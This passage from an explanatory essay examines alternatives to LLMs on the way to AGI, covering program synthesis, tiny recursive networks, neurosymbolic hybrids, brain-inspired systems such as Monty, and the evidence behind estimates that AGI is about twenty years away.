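Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes the plan as a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining. This plan moves further from LLMs than Silver's paper with Sutton, which allowed an agent to use one when planning. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that Silver considers LLMs fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge, although he played a central role in building Gemini.

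Ineffable was formed in November 2025 and Silver became a director in January 2026, according to British company records cited by Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

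By September the company had added six people it calls cofounders. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, including Espeholt, whose IMPALA experiments showed transfer between similar tasks, and Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning. Ineffable confirmed the appointments but declined to comment further. In these disclosures, it has described its aim, funding, computers and staff, but not how an agent that starts with no human text will explore well enough to earn its first rewards outside a game.

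## What do program synthesis, hybrid and brain-inspired systems offer?

LeCun and Silver want to change what neural networks learn from, but their systems would still store what they learned as a large set of weights. Other researchers want to store knowledge in a different form. Some search for short computer programs, some join networks to explicit symbols and rules, and some copy the structure of the brain.

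### Searching for a program

Program synthesis means finding a program automatically from a description of what it should do, which may be only a few examples. It fits François Chollet's measure of intelligence well because the measure treats a task as the shortest program that performs it.

Here is an invented grid puzzle, much easier than a real one from ARC-AGI. R is a red cell, B is a blue one, dots are empty cells, and slashes separate the rows.

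| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R..` / `...` / `...` | `...` / `...` / `..B` |
| Example 2 | `...` / `.R.` / `...` | `...` / `...` / `.B.` |
| Test | `R..` / `.R.` / `R..` | ? |

Suppose the solver has a language of 50 operations on grids and tries every program in order of length. No single operation fits. "Rotate by half a turn, then turn red into blue" fits the first example, but in the second it leaves the cell in the centre. At length three, the solver finds a program that fits both:

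1. Mirror the grid left to right.
2. Let every coloured cell fall to the bottom of its column.
3. Turn red into blue.

On the test grid, this gives `...` / `..B` / `.BB`.

Two examples can be enough to find the right program because the solver rejects any program that gets even one cell wrong. It tries the shortest programs first because a long one could just list the example answers, which would be useless on the test grid. The right program works on a grid of any size, with no further training.

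The number of candidate programs makes the search slow. With 50 operations, there are 50ᵏ programs of length k. The times below assume the solver tests a million programs a second.

| Length | Programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 313 million | 5 minutes |
| 7 | 781 billion | 9 days |
| 10 | 98 million billion | 3,100 years |

A neural network can guide the search by ranking the operations based on the examples. If the solver tries only the top five at each step, there are 5¹⁰ programs of length ten, or about 10 million, and the search takes ten seconds. But the right operation has to be in the top five every time. If it is there in 90% of steps, the solver finds a ten-step program only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

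*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* identifies this growth as one of the main obstacles on the later ARC tests, where puzzles that combine more than two or three steps overwhelmed the methods of early 2026. The seven systems it compared on both puzzle sets lost 23% to 77% of their ARC-AGI-1 score when tested on ARC-AGI-2. The seven included neural systems, so program search is not the only approach that struggles with long chains of steps.

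The language matters too, since a solver without a "fall to the bottom" operation would need a much longer program. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, extends its own language. It finds code that its solutions share, adds it as new operations, and trains a network to predict which operations a new problem needs. A program that took ten steps may then need only three. This transfer is unusually easy to see, because anyone can read the new operation and find where the system reuses it. Ellis and colleagues applied DreamCoder to eight domains, but it built a separate library of operations for each, so they did not show transfer between domains.

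### Programs written by LLMs

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, searched combinations of hand-written operations without a neural network and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. More recent methods do better, mostly by using an LLM to guide the search. ARC Prize reports that SOAR, which took second place in its 2025 paper awards, solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. SOAR needs no hand-written language of operations. An LLM proposes programs, the system improves the promising ones, and the LLM then trains on the record of the search.

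The third-placed entry, CompressARC, used no pretraining. It trains a small network from scratch on each puzzle separately, looking for the most compact description of that puzzle, and solved 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Those scores are impressive without any prior training, but CompressARC doesn't carry over anything it learns from one puzzle to the next.

Researchers outside the ARC contests have noticed the same shift. According to the announcement of *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models* (2026), a talk at the programming-languages conference POPL, LLMs have reshaped program synthesis by providing a powerful but opaque way to generate code. For decades the field had relied on formal methods and exhaustive search, often putting guaranteed correctness ahead of scale.

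Chollet thinks something better than an LLM can guide program synthesis. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* reports that he left Google after ten years and founded the laboratory Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Ndea says its first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis. By April 2026, it was quoting Chollet as saying that it was building an alternative to deep learning itself, called "Symbolic Descent". The name suggests a counterpart to gradient descent that improves symbolic programs instead of weights. Improving programs this way is difficult because changing one operation can ruin a program, while a small change to a weight usually changes a network's output only slightly. Ndea's announcements contain no test results, so there is no score to compare with an LLM's.

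### Tiny networks that work in loops

A second approach keeps the neural network but makes it very small and runs it repeatedly. ARC Prize considers this similar to program synthesis because training makes the weights represent a program that solves the task.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) drew attention in June 2025 with a reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1, using 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks. Its two networks run at different speeds, a design its developers justified by comparison with the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has seven million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. At the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2, though LLM systems have since passed 90%.

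TRM holds three things in numerical form: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a set of working notes z.

1. The network updates z six times, using x, y and z.
2. It updates y once, using y and z.
3. It does steps 1 and 2 three times in all.
4. It starts again from the new y and z, for up to 16 rounds.

Each update passes through two layers, so the longest chain of computation is:

2 layers × 7 updates × 3 repeats × 16 rounds = 672 layers

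GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, had 96 layers. Steven Byrnes had argued that an LLM's forward pass has too few sequential steps, and that a written token carries very little information back to the lower layers. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) feeds its full current answer (y) and latent reasoning state (z) back into the bottom of the network each time.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested variants on very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 for training and 423,000 for testing.

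| Version | Weights | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
| TRM with two networks, as in HRM | 10 million | 82.4% |
| TRM with fewer repeats | 5 million | 73.7% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 5 million | 56.5% |

As a shortcut, HRM adjusted its weights using only the last two updates in each round, on the assumption that the numbers had settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that they probably had not. Training through a full cycle of updates accounts for nearly all of the improvement over HRM, and dividing the work between two networks made results somewhat worse.

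### What the independent checks found

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. ARC Prize also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, as described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The hierarchy, which had attracted most of the attention, raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0% compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Refining the answer over several rounds raised accuracy from 19% to 39%.

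ARC Prize also found that learning from other puzzles helped only a little. HRM and TRM both train on the worked examples of the puzzles they are tested on, with only the final answers held back. This is allowed because every solver gets those examples, but an LLM reads them in its input, while HRM and TRM have to be trained on them. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance came from memorising how to solve those particular puzzles.

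*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about TRM. The network receives a label identifying each puzzle, and it solved nothing when the researchers replaced that label with a blank or random one. About 11 percentage points of its score came from taking a vote over its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. The network also reached most of its final accuracy in the first round. That seems to conflict with the Sudoku results, but ARC Prize had found that HRM's repeated rounds helped mainly during training, so repetition may produce a better network that then doesn't need many rounds. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes the gains to repetition instead of hierarchy, and its own looped transformer reached 53.8% and 16.0% on the two puzzle sets.

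Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles, so they do not transfer between kinds of task. The best design also varies by task. The Sudoku version has no attention, and it solved no mazes when trained on them. The evidence for transfer within ARC is slightly better. In late 2025 Ronan McGovern trained a TRM on 1,280 public puzzles for over 700,000 steps, and it then needed only 12,500 more steps to solve 6.67% of a set of hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The network probably learned something useful from the public puzzles, but this is near transfer, and the score is low.

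TRM shows that a network with no text pretraining can learn a hard kind of puzzle from very few examples. But it has no equivalent of the starting point that text pretraining gives an LLM for thousands of other tasks.

### Marcus on variables and composition

Gary Marcus's case for hybrids predates LLMs. In the 1990s he argued that standard neural networks cannot learn a rule that applies to any input, because such a rule needs a variable, a placeholder that can hold any value.

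His best-known example is copying a binary number. Suppose a network trains only on even numbers, which end in 0. Leaving out the other inputs, its last output is:

last output = w × last input + b

Training changes w in proportion to the error times the last input. That input is 0 in every training example, so w keeps its random starting value. When the network sees 1111, its last output depends on that random value. A person shown the same examples would probably guess the rule "output = input" and copy 1111 correctly.

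In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants can learn this kind of rule. The infants heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then listened longer to new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new syllables in the original pattern. Because all the test syllables were new, the infants had evidently learned something about the pattern itself.

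The second half of the argument concerns composition, the way a sentence's meaning comes from its parts and their arrangement. Anyone who understands "the cat chased the dog" also understands "the dog chased the cat". A system that stores "chaser" and "chased" as slots can fill them with anything, while a network that has only learned which words tend to occur together may mix the two sentences up.

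The copying example does not apply to transformers, which use the same weights at every position in the text. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. This mechanism works even on strings of random tokens, so it behaves much like a variable.

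Marcus can still argue that LLMs apply rules unreliably. In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models solved small stacks but failed completely on larger ones, even when the prompt contained the procedure. However, a stack of ten discs takes 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would have only a 36% chance of finishing without a mistake (0.999¹⁰²³). A person working from memory would often fail too. Critics of the study pointed out that models could write a short program that solves any size of stack. The program contains variables, which a computer applies without error.

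### How a hybrid divides the work

AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google and New York University described in *Nature* in 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A symbolic engine derives everything that follows from the known facts by fixed rules, such as those for congruent triangles. But many proofs also require adding a new point or line, chosen from endless possibilities. A transformer with 151 million weights picks which to try.

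Take a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equal, and suppose the system has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

1. The engine applies its rules and gets stuck.
2. The network suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine notes that AB = AC, BD = CD, and both smaller triangles share the side AD.
4. It concludes that the triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

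The engine alone solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems. It solved 18 with human experts' rules of thumb for adding points and 25 with the network, so both parts contribute. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The network was trained on 100 million machine-generated theorems and no human text, so AlphaGeometry is a non-LLM success.

AlphaGeometry's weak point is its reliance on human work. People wrote its engine's rules, which cover only geometry, and translated the problems into its formal language. It is reliable because mathematicians had already made geometry precise, and it can't formalize another field by itself. A similar system for contract law would need rules for terms such as "reasonable delay", on which lawyers themselves disagree.

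### Does an LLM with a proof checker count?

Some neurosymbolic systems include LLMs. An LLM that passes its proofs to a checker such as Lean is neurosymbolic in the ordinary sense, because it combines a neural network with a symbolic program. Marcus argued in July 2025 that LLMs that run code had vindicated the neurosymbolic approach.

Marcus has a point against anyone who said that scaling up a bare network would be enough. But the symbolic part does a different job in systems that combine an LLM with Lean than it does in AlphaGeometry, which still solves 14 problems without its network. Lean proposes no proofs without the LLM, while the LLM can still propose them without Lean, though with more errors. Because the LLM supplies the general ability, these systems are evidence against the claim that AGI needs a replacement for LLMs. They are compatible with Marcus's more modest claim that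 a network needs symbolic help.

In a 2020 paper, Marcus also called for large stores of explicit knowledge, reasoning over that knowledge, and internal models of the world that the system updates as events unfold. An LLM that occasionally runs a program has none of these in the form he described. Researchers could test whether it needs them by giving the same LLM a text notebook in one condition and an explicit database of objects and relations in the other, then comparing its performance on long tasks with many changing facts.

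### Hyperon

OpenCog Hyperon is the most ambitious attempt to build a general hybrid system. It is led by Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". Hyperon's methods, including neural networks, logical inference and the evolution of programs, share one large store of linked facts and procedures called the Atomspace. Programs written in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, are kept in the same store, so they can inspect and rewrite themselves and each other.

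One component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, reasons with uncertain facts. Suppose it knows that 90% of mugs are ceramic and that 80% of ceramic things break when dropped. Among all the objects in the house, 20% are ceramic and 30% break. It first works out how often non-ceramic objects break:

(0.30 − 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.80 = 17.5%

It then combines the two cases for a mug:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.175 = 73.75%

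Anyone can check each step, which is not true of an LLM's answer. But the calculation assumes that once the material is known, being a mug makes no further difference, and a person or another system has to supply the facts. The reasoning system also has to choose among a vast number of possible inferences, the same problem that limits program search.

Hyperon's public achievements so far are mostly software and small demonstrations. Goertzel and colleagues' main paper, from 2023, sets out a design and contains no results on a broad test of ability. In late 2024 the alliance of companies behind Hyperon presented AIRIS, an agent that learns rules about cause and effect by observation, and showed it navigating Minecraft. That is a modest form of learning from experience. The shared store is meant to let one method's discoveries help another, which would be a route to far transfer, but these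 demonstrations did not measure such transfer.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes thinks the algorithm we need for AGI already exists in the human brain, which learns across domains without being an LLM. In 2025 he argued that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex consists of some 100 million similar units, each with about six layers. The same design, without modification, let humans learn to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah.

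The last step is hard to dispute, since people are generally intelligent without having been pretrained on the internet. It supports the claim that some other architecture can produce AGI, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't, or explain how the algorithm works. Byrnes himself says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do, and that the simulations based on them are unimpressive.

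Critics reply that evolution supplied much of the design. Many animals can walk within hours of birth, which they can't have learned by trial and error. Byrnes answers that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can store at most 750 megabytes for the whole body, compared with about 350 gigabytes for GPT-3's weights.

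The comparison makes it very unlikely that people are born with anything like an LLM's store of facts. But 750 megabytes is plenty of room for an intricate learning algorithm, with special wiring for each brain region and a built-in schedule for what to learn when. We also can't judge from its size how hard that algorithm was to find. A short program can be extremely difficult to discover, as the earlier table of search times shows, and evolution worked over hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

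Some of the ability may lie outside the cortex. One of Byrnes's readers, who had modelled other parts of the brain, thought the cortex does something similar to a transformer, and that LLMs mainly lack an equivalent of the older structures beneath it. On that view, AGI would look like an LLM with additions. People with modern brains lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so the achievements on Byrnes's list also depended on large societies that built up knowledge over many generations.

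### Could one gaming processor train it?

Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI would need about as much computing power as one consumer gaming processor, for training as well as for use. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for LLMs in 2022. Taking his figure for GPT-4, and assuming that a gaming processor does about 10¹⁴ operations a second:

GPT-4: 2 × 10²⁵ operations

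one thousandth: 2 × 10²² operations

time on one gaming processor: 2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6 years

Byrnes says a single processor might take many months, so he must expect training to need considerably less than a thousandth. He thinks researchers would in practice use about ten Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would finish in about 23 days.

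Another reader estimated that the brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, which would take the gaming processor 95 years. A third pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming processor. These figures differ so much because nobody knows which of the brain's activities matter for intelligence and which just keep the cells working. Byrnes says that his own estimate depends on his opinions about what the brain computes. If he is right, a small group could build AGI with equipment it could afford, but confirming the estimate would require a theory of the cortex that does not yet exist.

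The other main objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a long time to find. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework, and the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize.

A better version of the objection is that someone should have a crude version of such a powerful algorithm before anyone has the complete one, and that the crude version should already be useful. Byrnes expects the method to remain a niche interest until shortly before it works. The early history of deep learning partly supports him, since most AI researchers ignored it until 2012, but it already had commercial uses by then, such as reading handwritten cheques. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, have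 roughly matched its performance, but none has done much better. That could mean that better architectures have little left to offer, or that all of these designs share a limitation that a very different method would avoid.

### Thousand Brains

Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex is one of the few that researchers have turned into a working system with published measurements. He holds that each small column of the cortex learns complete models of objects by sensing them as the body moves. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) proposed an AI based on this idea and called it complementary to existing approaches. The first version is named Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who proposed that the cortex repeats one basic unit.

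Monty recognises objects in a simulator through a small moving patch, rather like someone looking through a straw. It stores each object as a set of points in three dimensions, with the shape and colour of the surface at each. To identify an object, it keeps thousands of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation and a location on that object. After each movement, it updates the location:

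new location = old location + movement, turned to match the hypothesised rotation

Suppose one hypothesis is "a mug lying on its side, touched 4 cm below the rim", and the patch moves 4 cm towards the rim. If Monty now senses a sharp curve, the evidence for the hypothesis rises. A flat wall lowers it, but a wrong colour never does. Monty can also calculate where its two leading hypotheses differ most and look there, for example checking for a handle to tell a mug from a soup can.

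Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested one such system on 77 household objects. It identified 98.6% of them in orientations it had learned, 93.0% in new ones, and 88.1% in new ones with noise added to its sensory input. When they also made every object the same blue, it identified 73.1%.

Monty also learns quickly. After one view of each object, it identified about half, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch on the same images. When the objects came one at a time, Monty kept nearly all of what it had learned, while even a transformer pretrained on 14 million images forgot the earlier ones. Leadholm and colleagues estimate that Monty needed 528 million times less computation to learn than the pretrained transformer did.

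The comparison somewhat favours Monty. Monty receives depth and surface direction in a form made for building 3D models, while the transformer has to work them out from pixels. The computing figure also counts all of the transformer's pretraining towards this one task, although the same pretrained network could serve many others. The comparison also left out retraining the transformer on earlier objects, the standard way to reduce forgetting.

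Monty performs much worse outside the simulator. In the Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments*, it learned 12 objects from 3D scans and then had to recognise them in tablet-camera images. It was right 73% of the time in ordinary conditions, 44% in bright light, 40% when a hand covered part of the object, and 35% in dim light. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time. A student also reported, in *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*, that Monty failed on nearly all rotated handwritten characters, though a mistake in the set-up may explain that.

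Monty also lacks some capabilities that Hawkins's theory requires. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out that Monty does not record the order in which it meets features, although Hawkins considers stored sequences essential to the brain's memory. Leadholm and colleagues add that Monty can't yet model moving objects, build objects out of parts, or plan actions that change its surroundings. Hawkins's theory holds that the brain uses the same kind of spatial model for mathematics and other abstract ideas as it does for objects. This would be a natural basis for far transfer, but Monty has been tested only on objects.

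Monty's resistance to forgetting works against transfer. It stores a separate model of each object and changes only the one it is learning, which protects old knowledge but means that learning 50 mugs doesn't help it learn the next one. Pretraining on 14 million unrelated images brought the transformer's accuracy up to Monty's, which is clear positive transfer, but the shared weights that made this possible also cause it to forget. Leadholm and colleagues plan to let Monty build objects from shared parts, so that it could reuse what it knows about handles. They will then have to show that changing the handle model for one mug doesn't damage Monty's models of other mugs.

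## Is about twenty years a reasonable estimate?

The twenty-year figure does not seem to come from any single person or study. Several people who doubt that today's LLMs will become AGI have given ranges that include it, mostly in interviews and blog posts. They include Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, two of OpenAI's co-founders.

| Person | When | Estimate | What would arrive | By a non-LLM route? |
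|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes | June 2025 | "probably 5 to 25 years" | Superintelligence | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A system that learns as well as a person | He has not named an architecture |
| Rich Sutton | March 2025 | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Human-like intelligence | Almost certainly |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | "the next decade or two" | AI able to automate about 95% of knowledge work | He leaves this open |
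| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade | Agents that work like employees | No |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | No date | Human-level AI | Yes |

### The reasons they give

Byrnes explains his range most fully. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he wrote that 10 or 20 years was more than enough time for people to invent, refine and scale up new techniques. He meant this as a warning to people who felt safe because they doubted LLMs, not as a forecast.

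*Foom & Doom 1* gives his range of 5 to 25 years. He supports the low end by pointing out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that a successor would not have to wait for anyone to build data centres or train a generation of experts. He supports the high end by arguing that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. He thinks less than five years is unlikely, given the state of current research, but adds that nobody really knows.

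The LLM example was picked in hindsight, after LLMs had succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton's capsule networks, another new design for neural networks, drew a lot of attention in 2017, the same year the transformer appeared, but came to little. A fair estimate of how fast new ideas develop would have to include ideas like that one.

Sutskever gave his range in an interview with Patel without explaining it. He expects the leading companies' current approach to stall, though they may still earn "stupendous" revenue. He says his own company has a different technical approach, based on ideas about how models generalise. The post *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* objects that he offers neither evidence for the range nor engineering principles. The objection is fair, because nobody can check an estimate that depends on undisclosed ideas.

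According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and 2026 as the start of another age of research. If the new age of research also lasted eight years, it would end in 2034, within his range, but he does not make this argument.

Sutton gave his 50% odds when he won the Turing Award. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* reports that he linked these odds to the falling price of computing power and said he had a working plan, which has 12 stages. His odds cover success by anyone and by any method, but he said he didn't think LLMs were the direction that would lead to "full intelligence", so nearly all of the 50% must rest on other methods. He had been more ambitious in 2023. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial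 general intelligence by 2030* (2023) describes his partnership with the video-game programmer John Carmack, which aimed to create AGI by 2030.

LeCun's recent statements give no date for AGI. In February 2026 he said it was still years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He comes closest to a number in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says that human-level AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and that a published idea can take five, ten, twenty or thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. That range describes how long people take to adopt an existing idea, so it is not a forecast of AGI. In a 2024 podcast interview, he said the whole programme would take at least a decade and probably much more.

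Karpathy's estimate of a decade refers to fixing today's agents, although it is often cited in support of the sceptics. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that these agents, among other faults, are not intelligent enough, use computers poorly and cannot learn continually, and that working through these problems will take about a decade. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that by an agent Karpathy means something like an employee or an intern. If Karpathy is right, agents descended from LLMs may be doing such jobs by about 2035.

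Forecasters were choosing dates about twenty years away long before LLMs existed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Those dates had often passed without human-level AI arriving. Forecasters may favor twenty years because it is soon enough to matter but too far away for anyone to expect them to explain how it will happen.

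### An estimate from the age of past advances

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, based his estimate on the history of AI. He wanted to show that AGI need not be far away even if it needs a new paradigm. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. He applied it to the time since the last advance of a given size.

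The rule follows from one assumption, that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that advance and the next. The transformer is nine years old. If the next comparable advance arrives within three years, the whole gap will have lasted at most 12 years, so at least 9 ÷ 12 = 75% of it is already over. The chance that a randomly chosen moment falls in the last quarter of a gap is 25%. In general, for an advance that is *a* years old:

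chance of a comparable advance within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

The table applies the formula to five advances on Alexander's list. He worked out the transformer and deep learning himself.

| Advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 91% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years | 83% |
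| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 69% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 56% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 25% |

Someone who thinks deep learning is sound but the field went wrong with LLMs would use the transformer row, while someone who thinks deep learning must be combined with something equally important would use the row below. Alexander concludes that even these critics should assign about a 25% chance to the necessary advance arriving within three to five years, which is as soon as many LLM enthusiasts expect AGI.

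The answer depends heavily on the row, and the formula doesn't determine which row to use. Dating advances is also partly subjective. Alexander puts modern deep learning in 2010, while others would choose 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The gaps on his list shrink from 43 years to two, which might mean that progress is speeding up or that recent advances look bigger now than they will in 2050. A similar list written in 1990 would probably have included expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules that few AI researchers now see as a step towards AGI.

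The formula can also be far off in any single case. In 1977, ten years after multi-layer networks, it would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1987, but by Alexander's dates the next one came in 2010. It also leaves out everything known about the present, including how many researchers are working on the problem. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers roughly cancels out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and he expects contributions from AI to bring the next advance sooner than the formula implies.

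Sutton's two figures fit the formula exactly. A 25% chance within five years and a 50% chance within 15 both imply *a* = 15, which was deep learning's age, according to Alexander's list, when Sutton gave his odds. Nothing indicates that he used the formula, and two round numbers could match it by coincidence. For 2045, the formula would give 20 ÷ 35 = 57%.

### A new paradigm is not yet AGI

The formula estimates the wait for an advance as important as the transformer, but one such advance may not be enough for AGI. The critics themselves say that deep learning and the transformer were huge advances and that neither produced AGI.

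The odds are much lower if AGI needs a "few" breakthroughs, as LeCun suggests. If it needs two advances as big as the transformer, and researchers work on both at once with independent chances of success, the chance of having both within 20 years is 0.69 × 0.69 = 48%. For three, it is 33%. If each advance has to be as big as deep learning, the chance is 31% for two and 17% for three. The odds are lower still if researchers can't start on the second advance until they have the first.

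People also need time to develop an advance once they have it. If development takes d years, the advance has to arrive within 20 − d years:

chance of AGI within 20 years = (20 − d) ÷ (a + 20 − d)

This assumes that one advance is enough.

| Development time | Advance as big as the transformer | Advance as big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 56% |
| 2 years | 67% | 53% |
| 5 years | 63% | 48% |
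| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 15 years | 36% | 24% |

Alexander expects development to be short. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to repeat. However, ChatGPT was only the transformer's first major commercial success. By the critics' standard, the transformer has still not become AGI after nine years of development, so someone who shares their view would more naturally assume ten years.

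Byrnes expects the new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years. He thinks LLMs became useful quickly because they imitate people, whereas a brain-like system has to build human understanding from scratch. Once it could do that, he thinks, little would stop it from going further, just as AlphaZero needed little extra work to pass the best human players. Most of the difficulty would come earlier, so the two years cover only the last part of the work. His range of 5 to 25 years already includes the rest.

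The first long comment on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the two-year figure. The commenter says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet developers needed many years of research to get from that core to today's systems. Chess and Go programs also took years to go from ordinary to champion-level play. The commenter expects early versions to run on large computing clusters, perhaps combined with LLMs. People would then find it hard to say when the new paradigm had arrived, and some of the most important systems along the way could still be LLM systems.

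### What the surveys asked

Three large surveys are often cited in arguments about dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people, mostly academics, how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. In results published in March 2025, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. The survey question was not about when AGI would arrive. It was only about scaling, and "current AI approaches" includes more than LLMs. Someone who thinks an LLM needs one addition, such as a way to keep learning, could give the same answer as LeCun.

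The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among a separate group with strong forecasting records.

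People often repeat those dates without the condition. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so the experts would give even odds only for a date later than 2050. The 40% figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Respondents as a group gave even odds of this happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the latest figure is 2042. The estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2023 question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date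 was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

The dates 2050, 2047 and 2042 are 24, 21 and 16 years away, or about 20 on average, which may be why "about twenty years" sounds like expert consensus. But all three dates are for AGI by any route, including LLMs. None of the surveys included a question about when a non-LLM architecture would succeed, so they don't support that part of the claim. A survey could have respondents assume that LLM systems never reach AGI and then estimate when another architecture would.

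### Could LLMs find their own successor?

The wait could be much shorter if LLM systems speed up the research. Patel calls it "super implausible" that they will discover the missing algorithm themselves. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that people have failed to find it in most of a century, and that LLMs lack even the basic learning abilities of children. He also notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be a waste if they expected models to learn on the job soon.

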